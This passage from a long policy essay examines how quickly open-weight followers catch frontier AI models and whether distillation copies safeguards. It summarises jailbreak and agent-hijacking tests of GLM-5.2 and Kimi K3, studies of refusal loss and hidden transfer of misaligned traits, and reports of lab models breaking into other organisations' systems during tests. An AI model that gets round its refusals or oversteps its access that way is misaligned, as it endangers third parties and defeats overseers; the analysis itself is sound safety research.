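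Cloutier and colleagues claim a steadier trend. They divide the history of language models into three eras and find that the time followers take to catch an era's first leading model halves with each new era. Followers took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, the first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers treat as the start of the era of AI agents. But GPT-5.2, OpenAI's flagship at the time, did better than Opus 4.5 on the researchers' own tests, and followers took six months to pass it. If the era starts with GPT-5.2 instead, the time fell by less than a third from the previous era. Three eras are also too few to show that the halving is a law.

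Other measurements differ on whether the gap is narrowing. AISI saw the cyber gap narrow between 2025 and mid-2026. Epoch AI's overall average gap grew from three months to four, and the gap had been smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, on both public and secret benchmarks. Mozilla found open-weight models five points behind on Epoch AI's index on 1 September, compared with an average of eight earlier in the year. But Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 had just been released, so a narrow gap was to be expected.

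Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, wrote that the leading Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai had not followed up their summer releases by mid-October, while American companies had begun to publish strong open-weight models again. Meta's Muse Spark Open became the best American open-weight model by a wide margin. It was still competing with Chinese models several months old, but Lambert thought the gap between the two countries' open-weight models had roughly halved.

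Kimi K3.1 Pro ended the pause on 4 November and cut the lag to 64 days, from 95 for K3 in July. Ergo took the American lead in December, about three months behind K3.1 Pro by Raschka's measure. So the newest overall figures do not show the gap widening. For cyber ability, Barry's October estimate of the lag is longer than the four months CAISI estimated for GLM-5.2 in June, but the two used different tests, so this is only weak evidence that the gap grew.

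The gap grows by a day each day until a trailing developer releases a better model, and then it drops. Chinese developers now expect longer waits between major releases. If no open-weight model improves on K3.1 Pro before the end of March 2027, its lag behind the frontier will have reached 211 days, or about seven months.

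## Whether followers' models keep the safeguards

A follower can match a leader's abilities without matching its safeguards. Anthropic expects distilled models to lose the original's safeguards, but it published no safeguard tests of the accused companies' models. Government testers have since found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but never refused when they asked it to build working attacks on a browser.

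### What a copy can carry over

A student model learns the behaviour in its training examples. A distiller who wants programming skill sends the teacher model programming tasks, and the answers contain few refusals because few of the tasks call for one. The distiller also has reason to discard any refusals along with the other failed answers. The student therefore learns to refuse only if the distiller asks harmful questions and trains it on the refusals.

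A provider's filters and monitoring never carry over to a distilled model, because the distiller sees only that some requests fail. But the filters do limit what the distiller can collect. If they block every request for a dangerous recipe, the distiller has no such recipes to train on. Filtering probably helps more in biology than in hacking, because a model that has learned to find and fix software flaws has also learned much of what exploiting them requires.

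*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether skills and refusals copy equally well. The researchers gave some teacher models knowledge of a particular exam and trained others to refuse any request containing a trigger, such as a made-up word. The 2nd group refused at least 98.5% of triggered requests. The researchers then trained student models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the teachers' answers to 3,000 ordinary questions, or on lists of numbers the teachers had written.

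Some of the student models picked up the teacher's exam knowledge. After training on ordinary answers, the smallest student's score on a school science test rose from 50% to 57%, compared with 49% after the same training from a teacher without that knowledge. Students trained on sampled answers did not pick up the teacher's refusals, and on average refused 1.7% of triggered requests, slightly less than before. Those trained on the teacher's full output probabilities refused 20% on average and 85.5% in the best case.

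Like these triggered refusals, a safety refusal appears only in response to a certain kind of request, and harmless training questions never prompt one. Anyone copying a private model has to work from sampled answers, so this experiment suggests that they will copy its skills but not its refusals. Copying an open-weight teacher, whose full probabilities are available, might preserve more of the refusals. But the triggers were arbitrary words, and most of the results come from a single training run. A real model's caution may affect more of its ordinary answers than a trigger does, in which case more of that caution would carry over to the copy.

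### The government tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, including planning an attack, building malicious code and evading defences. Each had an explicitly malicious or unauthorized purpose. The testers sent them to GLM-5.2 as written, then again using the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get round a model's refusals. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times, and the jailbreaks often reduced the relevant detail in its replies.

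The testers also gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, the set of flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, and let it work for up to 300 turns on each. It never refused. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2's safeguards do not fully prevent it from helping with attacks when the request isn't openly malicious. Attackers don't need to state their purpose, so a model that refuses only openly malicious requests stops mainly careless attackers.

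But browser makers and security researchers also build such attacks, to find out how serious a flaw is. A model that refused all ten tasks would not have helped them, just as the stricter models did not help Hugging Face's staff in July. The result therefore partly reflects a decision about which users to serve.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models tested. CAISI measured how often and in how much detail the models answered but did not check whether the answers were correct, so we can't tell how much they would help someone trying to cause harm.

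CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document that the model reads while working for someone else. None of the public attacks CAISI tried succeeded against GLM-5.2. When the testers used an automated system to develop new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American ones. This resistance helps protect GLM-5.2's users, but it doesn't restrain a user who means harm.

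The set-up favoured the American models in one respect. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, without Z.ai's filters, while the American models had their filters switched on. This is the right comparison for predicting which model an attacker would choose, because an attacker can also run GLM-5.2 without filters. But it cannot show whether Z.ai's refusal training was less thorough than the American companies', because some of the American models' refusals may have come from filters.

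CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals in place. People who download the model can remove them, so a determined user could get at least as much help from it as the tests showed.

Much less is known about Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI reported that its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations during their tests in July. They gave no refusal rates and did not report on biology. The American models in the tests ran without their system-level safeguards, so the results don't show how K3 compares with the versions the public gets.

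Moonshot runs a filter on K3 on its own service, but the model was also available without that filter within weeks of its release. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested K3 on Moonshot's service with the filter active, and on another company's servers with the official weights and no such filter. The two set-ups also differed in whether the model reasoned before answering, so any difference in its replies cannot be attributed to the filter alone.

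### Training a student on refusals

A follower that wanted the leader's refusals could deliberately try to copy them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this with OpenAI's o1-mini in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. They sent o1-mini about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages, then trained three small open-weight models on its replies. They tested the trained models on 3,150 other harmful prompts, some in languages not used in the training. The table gives the percentage of prompts that drew an unsafe answer.

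| Student | Before training | After training on all replies | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

Gemma became four times as likely to give an unsafe answer after training on the replies of a safer model, which had answered 3.1% of the prompts unsafely. Qwen3 became slightly less safe, and the change in Llama was too small to distinguish from chance.

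Zhang and colleagues partly blame the subtler replies from the teacher model, o1-mini. About a third of its replies were not plain refusals but did things such as discussing a sensitive piece of history or steering a dangerous role-play somewhere harmless. A small student model may learn to engage with such subjects without learning where to stop. When the researchers kept only the plain refusals, Llama and Qwen3 ended up safer than they had started, but Gemma still ended up less safe.

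So a developer can copy refusals, but someone has to sort the examples and test the result. The full training also lowered the three student models' scores on a test of school mathematics by between 5 and 8 percentage points, and removing the subtler replies did little to restore them. A follower that competes on test scores therefore has a reason to skip this work.

Other researchers have had more success with deliberately copying safety behaviour from one model to another. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher model refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but its students learned the safety behaviour without also learning to refuse harmless requests. However, it is hard to predict how the choice of teacher will affect the student. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), students still differed from their teachers in safety after training meant to teach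 them safe reasoning, and a larger or more capable teacher did not always produce a safer student.

### Losing refusals that were already there

Most student models have already had some training when distillation begins, and they often already refuse some requests. Distilling them on harmless material can weaken those refusals. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three teacher-student pairs on everyday instructions. The teachers had 7 to 9 billion parameters and the students 2 to 3 billion, and each student came from the same model family as its teacher.

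On the test where each student's safety fell most, distillation raised the share of harmful requests it complied with from 12% to 40% for Llama, from 16% to 51% for Gemma, and from 18% to 31% for Qwen. The researchers also trained the same students on the same instructions, using the answers that came with the data instead of a teacher's. This raised the original rates to 23%, 53% and 32%. Ordinary training therefore did as much damage as distillation in Gemma and Qwen, and distillation was clearly worse only in Llama.

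The losses depended heavily on the format of the training text and were largest when both teacher and student used text marked up as a chat. When only one of them did, the increases for Llama and Gemma were at most a little over two percentage points. A developer who chose a format for convenience could weaken the model's refusals without noticing, unless someone retested them.

Copies made by distillation can be less safe in some ways and safer in others. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), models that had learned to reason from a stronger teacher produced stereotypes in 10.5% of harmless conversations, compared with 4.9% for ordinary instruction-trained models. But under one kind of attack on private data, they leaked the data about 50% of the time, compared with 97% for the ordinary models.

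### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model trained on another model's output can also pick up traits that no reader could find in its training examples. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in *Nature* in April, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a model to prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained a second copy of the same model on the lists. The second copy then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

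Worse traits passed from teacher to student in the same way. The researchers trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on insecure computer code, which made it behave badly in general, and then had it write number lists. A student model trained on those lists gave misaligned answers, some endorsing crime or violence, to about 10% of neutral questions. When the teacher wrote correct solutions to school mathematics problems instead, the figure was about 8%, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers.

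The effect appeared reliably only when teacher and student had the same or a closely matched starting model. It mostly failed between GPT-4.1 nano and the open-weight Qwen2.5. So if a Chinese laboratory trains its own base model on Claude's answers, that model should not pick up Claude's hidden traits, good or bad. The risk is greater when a developer makes small versions of its own flagship model, or when someone trains an open-weight model on a related model's answers.

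In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) measured how much unsafe behaviour passes in that situation. They weakened the refusals of 7-billion-parameter teacher models to different degrees, then trained students from the same starting model on the teachers' answers to harmless questions. They divided the rise in the student's unsafe answers by the rise in the teacher's. One weakened Qwen2.5 teacher complied with 92 of 100 harmful prompts, up from 4. Its student complied with 60, compared with 6 for a student of the unweakened teacher. The student's increase of 54 was therefore 61% of the teacher's increase of 88.

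The Llama 2 student stayed safe for longer as its teacher became less safe. When the teacher complied with 45 of the harmful prompts, the student complied with only 5. The student became clearly less safe only after the teacher was complying with more than 90, and it then inherited 25% to 32% of the teacher's loss of safety. Depending on the model family, a small weakness in a flagship might therefore disappear in its smaller versions or show up in all of them.

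Hidden transfer may not occur at all in a laboratory's main training runs. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the animal experiments on open-weight models of 4 and 7 billion parameters. LoRA is a low-compute form of training that adjusts a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

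Hidden transfer also depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. One student named the wolf 50% of the time under the prompt it had seen in training and 13% with no prompt, close to its 9% before training. Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results from models they trained through OpenAI's training service for customers. OpenAI doesn't disclose the method that service uses, so the two sets of results may not conflict. König and colleagues used a form of LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, and their percentages might be much lower with full training. For now, hidden transfer gives little reason to expect a follower's flagship model to be unsafe.

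### Copying or lack of investment

The largest student in these experiments on refusals had 14 billion parameters. Z.ai's current model, GLM-5.2, has about 750 billion, more than fifty times as many. Zhang and colleagues tried larger students and found that all of them got worse, but by very different amounts. The rate of unsafe answers rose by 8.4 percentage points in a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and by less than one point in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3. These figures don't allow a prediction for a model of GLM-5.2's size.

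The experiments also end earlier than a commercial developer's work would. After distilling a model, a laboratory can train it to refuse and test it again before release. The small-model results are good evidence that distillation doesn't automatically transfer refusals, but how often a finished model refuses depends on how much of this later work its developer does.

The work a company does on safeguards after distilling another model seems to matter a lot. GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models that CAISI tested and seemed harder to jailbreak, probably because Z.ai had put more effort into safeguards. If copying alone determined how well a model was protected, the six Chinese companies that American agencies accuse of distillation should have about equally unprotected models. This evidence is only suggestive, because the companies may have distilled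 different material in different amounts.

Z.ai still seems to have put much less into safeguards than into capabilities. It advertised GLM-5.2's coding scores at launch but reported no safeguard results. It took more care with GLM-5.3, but Fasano and colleagues still got past its safeguards in most of their simulated attempts. Either Z.ai did too little, or refusals of this kind are hard to make robust even for a developer that tries.

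The leaders have not solved the problem either. Even o1-mini, the safe teacher in the refusal experiment, gave an unsafe answer to about one harmful prompt in 32. GPT-4.1's weights are private, but Cloud and colleagues still turned it into a model that endorsed violence by using a training service that OpenAI sold to customers. The leaders' advantage lies largely in the safeguards they put around the model.

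It is therefore true that followers lack the leader's filters and monitoring, and partly true that they lack its refusals. But copying explains only some of this, because a developer that had never queried Claude would also have to train its own refusals and build its own filters. Measures against distillation can delay a follower, but they give it no reason to do that work. If its next model is late and under commercial pressure, it can easily save time by doing less work on safeguards.

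To separate the effects of copying from those of neglect, outsiders would need to see how a model's refusals changed during training, but most developers of open-weight models publish only the finished weights. In November the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi released the six models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), the largest of which has about 375 billion parameters. The team also released 380 saved versions from different stages of training, its own evaluation of safety in chat and agent work, and training data that included about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. Researchers can now test successive versions with the same harmful requests to see at which stages refusals appear or weaken.

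## How much harm a pledge prevents after copies appear

Anyone can now download a strong AI model and retrain it until it stops refusing harmful requests. Even so, the leading developer's safeguards could still prevent most of the harm they prevented before such copies existed. A copy undoes that protection only if blocked users switch to it and it helps them about as well as the original would have.

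### "If I don't, someone else will"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover, in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975), examined the excuse behind this conclusion, that someone else will do the harm if I don't. In one of his examples, a scientist considering a job developing chemical weapons admits that the world would be better off without the research, but points out that someone equally qualified will take the job otherwise. His other example was British arms sales to South Africa. Most people reject the same excuse for a contract killer, even though there is always another for hire, but Glover thought it was hard to refute for anyone who judges acts by their results.

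People sometimes make a weaker claim, that their own contribution is too small to matter. Glover answered it with a story about 100 bandits who raid a village where 100 people each have a plate of 100 beans. If each bandit steals one villager's lunch, each has harmed someone. The next week, each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, but the whole village goes hungry again. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. By the same reasoning, a company that loosens a filter and slightly raises the risk to a million people can't count the harm as zero.

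The bean example doesn't resolve the scientist's case, because refusing the job seems to leave the total harm unchanged. Asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't help much either. Glover cited the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that the question has to include all the relevant facts. One of those facts is that another scientist is ready to take the job, so refusing still seems to make no difference.

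Glover found a stronger case for refusing in its side effects. A scientist who refuses can do something useful instead, can campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite, and may make colleagues think less of the research. Glover thought these effects could be large if someone as famous as Bertrand Russell refused, but almost nonexistent if an obscure scientist did. A leading company is closer to Russell than to the obscure scientist. Boston Dynamics, for example, followed its pledge by supporting a law that would bind robot owners whatever brand they bought.

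Glover also described spirals, in which one person's act makes the next person more likely to do the same. For example, a small party that loses votes looks hopeless, and so loses more. Similarly, if one AI company drops a safeguard because a rival lacks it, a third company can cite them both as examples.

Some people would refuse harmful work even if their refusal changed nothing. Glover called this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian writer's line that the lie may come into the world, but not through him. A company could keep an ineffective pledge for the same reason. Glover objected that other people may be harmed by such a refusal, as they would be if a filter blocked defenders without stopping any attackers.

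The scientist's excuse also assumes that the replacement would start the same day and do the work equally well. AI companies that follow the leader are months late, and their products are often weaker. People can try to measure how closely those products replace the leader's.

### Marginal risk and its baseline

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a method for assessing how much risk open-weight models add to that from existing technology and private models. The analyst first identifies a specific threat, the risk that already exists and the defences against it. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily new defences could reduce it, and states the assumptions. For instance, an AI model that gives accurate information about a dangerous virus adds little risk if people can find the same information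 through a web search.

When they applied the method to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found the analysis incomplete in six. They also analyzed two threats themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use AI too. The marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people was considerable, in their judgment, because open-weight image models, some of which ran on a phone, had made such pictures easy for amateurs to produce.

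The finding about software flaws is now out of date. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search for flaws with open-weight models, and they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. By autumn 2026, GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox's published fixes into working attacks. The paper's method still applies, but the assessment has to be repeated for each new generation of models.

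Much of the later criticism concerns the baseline, the situation an analyst compares a new model with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, by Alaga and Chen (2025), contrasts the world before modern AI with a world that includes the riskiest models already available. If ten releases each raise the risk by 5% over the one before, an analyst who always uses the latest baseline will report an increase of only 5% each time, even though by the tenth release the risk is 63% above the original baseline.

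*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts AI developers with most mature safety-critical industries, which check whether a system meets fixed criteria against a stable baseline. AI developers use different baselines from one another and often compare themselves with rivals, so total risk can rise without anyone noticing.

Followers can use the same reasoning. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for Concordia AI and Z.ai, advises developers to compare a planned open-weight release with existing tools and private models, and to reserve the most intensive testing for releases that exceed the private frontier. A follower can therefore point to the leader's stronger model to justify lighter precautions, while the leader points to the follower's open one, and both may be right that they add little risk themselves.

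Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can compound across releases that each look acceptable, and they want developers to review periodically whether their thresholds still make sense. They also want stricter thresholds for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the weights after release. A private model with working filters doesn't give attackers its full abilities, so a developer that releases a model later shouldn't treat those abilities as already available.

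A company needs to know the marginal risk to decide whether one filter still prevents harm, and the total risk to decide whether the situation is tolerable. The marginal risk can be low simply because other developers have already made the total risk high.

### A formula for the harm avoided

The simple formula for premise 4 assumed that everyone who switches does the same harm with the copy. A fuller version allows for the copy's own safeguards and for the time that defences need to catch up. Let:

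- *h* be the number of harmful attempts a month;
- *e* be the share of them that the leader's safeguard stops;
- *T* be the months from the leader's release until defences catch up, after which attempts do no harm;
- *G* be the lead time, which is at most *T*;
- *s* be the share of blocked users who switch when the copy arrives;
- *k* be the share of switchers whom the copy itself stops.

The leader's safeguard deserves credit for the switchers whom the copy stops, since they would have succeeded with the leader's product if the leader had let them. The harm avoided is therefore

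*h* × *e* × [*G* + (*T* − *G*)(1 − *s*(1 − *k*))].

Suppose there are 100 attempts a month and the safeguard stops 90% of them. Defences take 12 months to catch up, and a copy arrives after four. Of the blocked users, 80% switch to the copy, which stops 10% of those, so 72% of blocked users (0.8 × 0.9) succeed with it. The safeguard therefore has its full effect for four months and 28% of that effect for the other eight, which is equivalent to 6.24 full months. At 90 attempts a month, it prevents about 562 attempts, compared with 1,080 if there were no copy.

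These values are invented, and the table shows what happens when they change.

| Values | Attempts prevented | Share of 1,080 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 562 | 52% |
| Lead time of 8 months instead of 4 | 821 | 76% |
| 40% of blocked users switch instead of 80% | 821 | 76% |
| The copy stops 50% of switchers instead of 10% | 792 | 73% |
| Everyone switches and the copy stops nobody | 360 | 33% |

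The copy undoes *h* × *e* × (*T* − *G*) × *s* × (1 − *k*) of the safeguard's work. Two of the results are identical because doubling the lead time from four months to eight halves the period in which the copy can do damage (*T* − *G*), which has the same effect as halving the share of users who switch (*s*). With a four-month lead, the safeguard still prevents a third of the harm it would have prevented alone, even if everyone switches and the copy stops nobody. It prevents nothing only if the copy also comes out on the same day as the original, which is possible with an equal rival at the frontier but not with a follower.

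There are estimates for some of these values. The best open-weight models in 2026 were mostly two to seven months behind the leading models. GLM-5.3's protections failed in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, which would put *k* between zero and 0.36. Tse and colleagues point out that one skilled team can also remove the refusals and publish the altered weights for everyone else, so *k* may be close to zero even for people who couldn't retrain a model themselves.

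With a lead time of two months and a copy that stops nobody, the safeguard prevents 17% of the harm it could have prevented without the copy if everyone switches, and 83% if only a fifth do. The result in this case depends mostly on *s*, the share who switch, which is also the least known value.

The formula leaves out several things that could change the answer. If the copy is weaker and switchers succeed with it only half as often, the starting case rises from 562 to 821. But the formula also omits harm the pledge itself may cause. When a filter turns away people investigating a break-in, as happened to Hugging Face's staff, some attacks they would have stopped may succeed. The formula also treats all attempts as equally harmful and the lead time, *G*, as fixed. The pledge may lengthen *G*, because a company that withholds a model deprives distillers of its answers.

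### Who switches

Measuring *s* would require following people after a safeguard blocked them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes one case that comes close. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's prime minister. The plan included fake emails from supposed foreign residents and negative comments online. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user returned and asked it to polish a report on what was clearly the same campaign.

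The refusal did not stop the operation. OpenAI found matching posts online that didn't appear to come from its models. The user described a wider effort with hundreds of staff that ran the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen on its own computers. OpenAI doesn't know whether one of those models replaced ChatGPT in planning this campaign or people wrote the plan themselves. An experienced propagandist may not need AI for a task like this.

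The campaign reached almost nobody. The YouTube videos that OpenAI found had fewer than ten views each, and the most popular meme on the art site Pixiv had 108. The user reported that social media platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days. OpenAI's safeguards probably had little to do with this failure, but they did help with detection. The user kept returning to ChatGPT for editing, which let OpenAI discover the operation, ban the account and publish what it had learned. The formula does not include this benefit.

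Other groups use several models at once, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that the company was increasingly finding such cases. Some Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to research phishing automation that they wanted to run on DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025). One group that OpenAI had disrupted also appeared in an Anthropic threat report. A Russian-linked influence operation used ChatGPT to write articles for African news sites and Google's Gemini for pictures.

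Attackers can combine models, which makes it harder to argue that a leading maker can safely drop a safeguard once a copy lacks it. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) list three conditions for the risk of misuse to stay the same after the leader drops the safeguard. Bad actors must know about the riskier model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. The researchers think the last condition is unlikely to be met, because two models can have different strengths. If ChatGPT were allowed to improve attack tools built for DeepSeek, an attacker could do more damage than with DeepSeek alone.

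State groups seem to have little trouble finding an alternative to safeguarded American models. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reported that state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and to write advanced malicious software. Chinese hackers also have other reasons to choose a Chinese model, including price and keeping their work out of an American company's records. Some may never have tried a safeguarded American model, so we can't assume they all switched from one.

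Many other attackers still use the leaders' products. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses logs of prompts that the security company Cisco Talos collected from attackers' machines running tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Boko Haram militants in Nigeria were using mostly closed AI models to plan attacks, according to a New York Times investigation cited in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

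These cases don't show that few people switch, because *s* counts only people whom a safeguard has blocked, and someone who gets useful help from a closed model has no reason to leave. They may instead show that the leaders' safeguards stop fewer attempts than the 90% in the example. The evidence also mostly misses attackers who run a model privately, since AI companies see only the people who use their services, and Talos's logs came from machines running cloud-based tools. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish, which would also make switching harder to count.

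Ordinary users are easier to track. The American company Vercel runs a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. Open-weight models handled 54% of the service's tokens on 25 August 2026, and a record 62% on 22 August, according to Xinhua's *AI '통제 이탈' 논란 속...中 오픈웨이트 모델 존재감 부상* (2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, credited Chinese models with most of the shift. These figures may not reflect most people's use, because a few heavy users can move a daily token count and developers on such a service can change models more easily than most people.

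Most of these developers probably wanted lower prices and more control, not to escape a safeguard. Still, their move makes later switching easier. As honest businesses adopt open-weight models, more companies offer to run them and more people learn to use them, including people with bad intentions.

The share of blocked users who switch to copies probably varies a lot between groups, so an average can mislead. Suppose state groups make a fifth of the attempts and always switch, while only 40% of everyone else does. Then 52% of blocked users switch. But if each state attempt does ten times as much harm as any other attempt, the switchers account for 83% of the harm. A safeguard could therefore still stop most amateurs but lose most of its effect on total harm.

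### Buying time for defences

A delay can help a lot if people use it to prepare. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, argued that AI's spread becomes harder to control as more developers become able to build it. They urged society to reduce the harm a given AI capability does once it has spread.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner proposes a plan that makes use of the delay before an ability spreads. Toner distinguishes between policies aimed at the frontier and policies aimed at a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid. Frontier work always requires enormous computing power, so governments can keep track of the few companies doing it. A fixed ability, however, gets cheaper every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until inspectors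 have to worry about the traces in anyone's garden soil. Controls would become more invasive and less effective.

Toner calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Companies can lengthen it by holding back strong models for a while. They can also forecast dangerous abilities earlier, so that defenders can start work before a leading company releases a model that has them. In 2025 Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens.

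Better preparation reduces *T* in the formula. With the starting values, 638 of the 1,200 attempts succeed before defences catch up. If defences take six months instead of 12, only 190 succeed. If defences still take 12 months but the lead doubles to eight months, 379 succeed. In this example, halving the time defences take prevents more harm than doubling the lead. If defences took five years, a four-month lead would be a small part of that period, and about 4,200 attempts would succeed.

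Toner admits the buffer may be too short. Several new threats could arrive at once, operators of critical infrastructure might be unable to change their systems in time, or someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. The lead times measured in 2026 make this worry more serious, since a few months is not long to overhaul a hospital's or a water company's computers. Forecasts can add some time, but they help little with an ability nobody expected.

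Delay can hurt defenders too. Tse and colleagues point out that open-weight models let defenders adapt a model and run it on their own systems, without depending on a provider. Early access from a leading developer helps the defenders it selects, but smaller organizations may have to wait for the public release. Whether the delay helps overall depends on how much the selected defenders can fix for everyone else, for example by repairing widely used software.

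A much longer delay would probably require government controls, which have their own drawbacks. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military confrontation, and could rely on the scarcity of enriched uranium. Model weights, by contrast, are files that people can copy in minutes. The difficulty of controlling them is a good reason to prefer short delays to permanent ones, as Toner does.

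### When the AI model itself is the danger

An AI model can also cause harm that nobody intended, by giving bad medical advice or by acting against its developer's instructions. The idea that a blocked attacker can switch to another product hardly applies here, because there is no attacker.

Harm from bad advice grows with the number of people exposed. If a company with 100 million users removes a protection against dangerous health advice, it exposes all of them, even if a rival has already removed the same protection. Williams and colleagues use this kind of case to argue that a company can raise the total risk even when it only weakens its protections to match a competitor's.

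The risk of loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways its developers can't stop or correct, also adds up differently across companies. Suppose three companies each run a system with an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 2.97%. If one company makes its system safe, that falls to 1.99%, so its pledge removes about a third of the risk whatever the other two do. The benefit is smaller if the same flaw affects all three systems, because one failure then makes the others more likely.

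Marginal reasoning, which counts only the risk each developer adds, is absurdly reassuring when the total risk is already very high. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* criticized this reasoning by comparing AI developers to careless biology laboratories. A laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic doesn't become acceptable because a second laboratory is also careless. A commenter replied with an example in which three developers are each 80% likely to build an AI capable of killing everyone and only 10% likely to make it safe. If the first to succeed determines the outcome, the chance of catastrophe is 86.4% with two developers and 89.3% with three, so the third adds less than three percentage points.

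The commenter corrected the post's claim that each developer contributes a large share of the risk, and the post's author accepted the correction. But the example also shows that a small marginal risk doesn't mean the total risk is small. The third developer could truthfully say that it barely changed the odds, even though everyone would still have a nearly 90% chance of dying.

The main arguments about copies were not meant to cover loss of control over AI. Kapoor and colleagues left AI takeover out of their analysis, and Toner is less hopeful that society could adapt to it. Tse and colleagues omit loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes it worse. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) normally estimates the risk without AI and then how much AI adds, but notes that loss of control has no such baseline.

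A system can also do harm before anyone outside the company can use it. Xinhua reported that by August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. Cheaper models were already available when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, but tighter isolation might still have prevented the attack. An analysis in Lawfare warned that some of the most serious future risks may come from systems that companies use internally, which rules about public releases would not cover.

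A promise to test and contain the strongest system keeps its value when a weaker copy appears. A promise to protect that system's weights from theft also keeps most of its value, because a thief would get abilities that no public model offers. Protecting those weights prevents less harm once followers catch up. Google DeepMind's safety policy, as quoted by Williams and colleagues, allows weaker security for a model that is no more capable than less protected public ones. This is reasonable for an old model if the company gives its newest one the stronger protection.

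## How competition has changed the pledges of AI companies

According to premise 5, companies will weaken their promises to contain powerful AI systems once cheap followers catch up. Anthropic's safety policy is a good test of this because the company has published every version since 2023 and explained most of the changes. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but much more because of rivals at its own level, politics and the difficulty of the safeguards than because of cheap copies.

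### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) covers catastrophic risks, such as an AI model directly causing thousands of deaths. In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own required safeguards. The levels were loosely modelled on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build them before it could put the required safeguards in place. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

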